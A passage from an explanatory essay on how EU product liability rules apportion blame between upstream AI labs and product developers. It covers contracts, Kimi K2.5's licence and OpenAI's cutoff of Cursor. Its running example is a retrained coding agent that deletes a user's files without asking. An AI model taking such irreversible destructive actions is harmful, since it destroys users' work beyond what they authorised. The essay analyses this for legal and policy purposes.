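share of deletions due to retraining = (10 − 1) / 10 = 90%

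Ana's deletion was then very probably due to the product developer's training. If the original model's rate was 6%, the share would be only 40%, and the original model would more likely than not have made the same deletion. Either way, a confirmation step in the harness might have prevented it, and the product developer was responsible for the harness.

### What the companies can agree between themselves

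Under the directive, a contract cannot limit the compensation a company owes to the injured person. But companies can still agree by contract which of them ultimately bears the cost. Before building on another company's model, for example, a company might ask for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover its losses.

Suppose a court awards Ana €8,000, and national law would make the upstream lab responsible for a quarter of it. If the product developer pays Ana, it can recover €2,000 from the lab. But if the developer has promised the lab that it will cover all losses from modified versions of the model, it bears the full €8,000. Under that promise, if Ana collects the money from the lab, the lab can reclaim all €8,000 from the developer, as long as the developer can afford to pay.

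Poland Insight's *EU Product Liability Rules Overhauled* expects the directive to lead to disputes over this kind of recovery, and says contracts between businesses will need highly precise clauses. If a model has been retrained, a promise to cover "defects in the model" could lead to a dispute over whose version it covers. A clearer contract would name a saved copy of the original weights and the tests both companies will use to compare it with the product.

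The directive lets a product maker agree in advance not to recover money from a micro or small company that supplied a defective software component. This could protect a small firm that fine-tunes models for a much larger product developer, although Ana could still claim from the small firm directly.

Contracts can also pass usage rules down the chain. An upstream lab may forbid a product developer from training competing models on its outputs, and require the developer to impose the same rule on its customers. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to enforce its terms of service and to ensure that the integration "provides for safety at scale". The lab usually has no contract with the final customer, so it depends on the product developer to enforce these rules.

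Companies can also agree to report incidents to each other. After Ana's deletion, the product developer might have three days to send the lab the model version, the relevant commands and the result of any attempt to reproduce the fault. The lab might also have three days to warn developers about a weakness it finds. Reporting is useful because a lab that hears from ten developers may notice a pattern that none of them could see alone.

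The contract should also cover how long each company keeps its records. Under the directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years. A developer that deletes old weights after six months could lose the evidence it needs to defend itself or to claim against its supplier.

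### Kimi K2.5's licence

Anyone who downloads open weights usually accepts a standard licence instead of negotiating a contract. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, a widely used open-source licence, with one added condition. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

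Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month. The condition would therefore have applied to Composer 2 if Cursor had relied on the public licence. Cursor sold the model under its own name, and the public learned about Kimi from an internal identifier, which suggests the interface did not display Kimi's name prominently.

This does not show that Cursor broke the licence, because a copyright owner can offer the same weights to a partner on different terms. The terms of Cursor's partnership with Moonshot are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include a separate rule on attribution.

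An attribution clause gives customers a clue to where a product came from, but it applies only above the threshold. A small company can build a medical chatbot on Kimi K2.5 without displaying the name in its interface. Even above the threshold, the clause does not require a developer to disclose how it retrained the model or whether the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

The rest of the licence puts almost all the risk on the user. Moonshot supplies the weights "as is", without warranty, and disclaims liability for claims arising from their use. A product developer that relies on the public licence would therefore struggle to recover its losses from Moonshot under the contract. But the disclaimer could not defeat a claim by Ana under the EU directive, and she never agreed to the licence.

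The licence doesn't list forbidden uses or require either party to report incidents to the other. Meta's Llama licences, by contrast, include an acceptable use policy, which gives Meta grounds to act against a company that breaks it. Meta first has to find out about the breach, however.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A contract for network access gives the upstream lab a much stronger remedy, because the lab can stop supplying the model. When OpenAI gave notice to end Cursor's access in August 2026, it said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. It said Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and cited his admission about xAI. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of a breach, and praised its team.

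According to Engadget, OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice of the shutoff, the longest the contract allowed, though Cursor could choose an earlier date. OpenAI also decided not to supply any future models, so even before the shutoff, Cursor would have fallen behind rivals that offered them.

Constantin reports that developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts and paying the standard prices. Cursor would then not have been the supplier.

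On the proposed date of 12 November, OpenAI extended the supply without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Under the December agreement, the product, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's advanced Astra model. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

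OpenAI has not described the agreement's stronger protections for its models and their outputs, so Clubic notes that it is impossible to tell what would prevent another dispute. Clubic also reports TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular coding product while trying to increase revenue before a stock market listing. Neither company has confirmed this.

An upstream lab can also withdraw a model even when there is no dispute. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 and several other models on 11 December 2026. Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A company that has spent months fine-tuning GPT-5 on OpenAI's computers therefore has to repeat the work on another model.

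Downloaded weights do not have this problem, but the upstream lab cannot repair existing copies. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous flaw in Kimi K2.5, it could publish corrected weights, but Cursor would have to repeat its own training to use them. Cursor might instead try using task arithmetic to add the correction to the weights it has already trained, but it would need to test whether the fix still worked.

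Moonshot's public licence does not require the company to publish a fix or warn anyone about the flaw. But under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control. A product developer that builds on open weights avoids the risk of a cutoff but may have to repair another lab's model by itself.

### Should the upstream lab share liability?

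In *Garcia*, the plaintiff's lawyer, Matt Bergman, told Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable as a maker of component parts. Google said that the two companies were entirely separate, and that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any part of it.

One argument for sharing liability is that the upstream lab knows the model best. It holds the original training records and may hear about faults from many developers. It can also fix a flaw once, so each product developer does not have to find it separately. According to Garcia's complaint, as summarised in the Florida court's order, Google refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot by Character.AI's founders to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. If that is true, Google knew about some of the risks before the company existed.

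Shared liability would also give labs a financial reason to make safety training more durable. Qi and colleagues showed that extending safety training beyond the opening words of a reply can reduce the damage from later fine-tuning. Shared liability would also help injured people if the product developer was a start-up with no money to pay them.

The argument against holding an upstream lab liable is that it may not control how others change or use its model. In Ana's case, the lab released a model that usually asked before deleting files, and another company trained it not to. If the lab had to pay for that, the product developer would have less reason to test its own work. Labs might also stop publishing weights, or offer them only to companies large enough to cover the claims. The directive is too new for anyone to know whether this will happen.

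Supporters of upstream liability can reply that labs know developers will retrain open weights, and that caution that disappears so easily was defective from the start. This argument is serious if a few hours of ordinary training removes the caution, but weaker if the product developer rewarded the model for hasty deletion over a long training run. Product developers can also read the research on lost safeguards, and only they can test the finished product before release.

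For a harm like Ana's, it therefore seems fairest for the product developer to compensate her in full and recover money from the lab only if the original model already had the fault, or if the lab knew about a weakness and did not warn developers. The formula comparing deletion rates could help to settle whether the original model had the fault, but establishing what the lab knew would require its internal records.

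The case for holding the lab liable is stronger when it keeps control of the model. A lab that runs the model on its own computers can monitor requests, within the contract's limits, and can correct or withdraw the model. But the product developer may share that control. For example, Apple can reportedly ask Google to change aspects of Gemini. If such a change made Siri defective, Google might be able to use the directive's defence for component makers that followed the product maker's instructions.

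Joint training is harder to judge because a court has no finished upstream model to compare with the product. The partners would need copies of the model saved before and after each training stage to show which stage introduced the fault.
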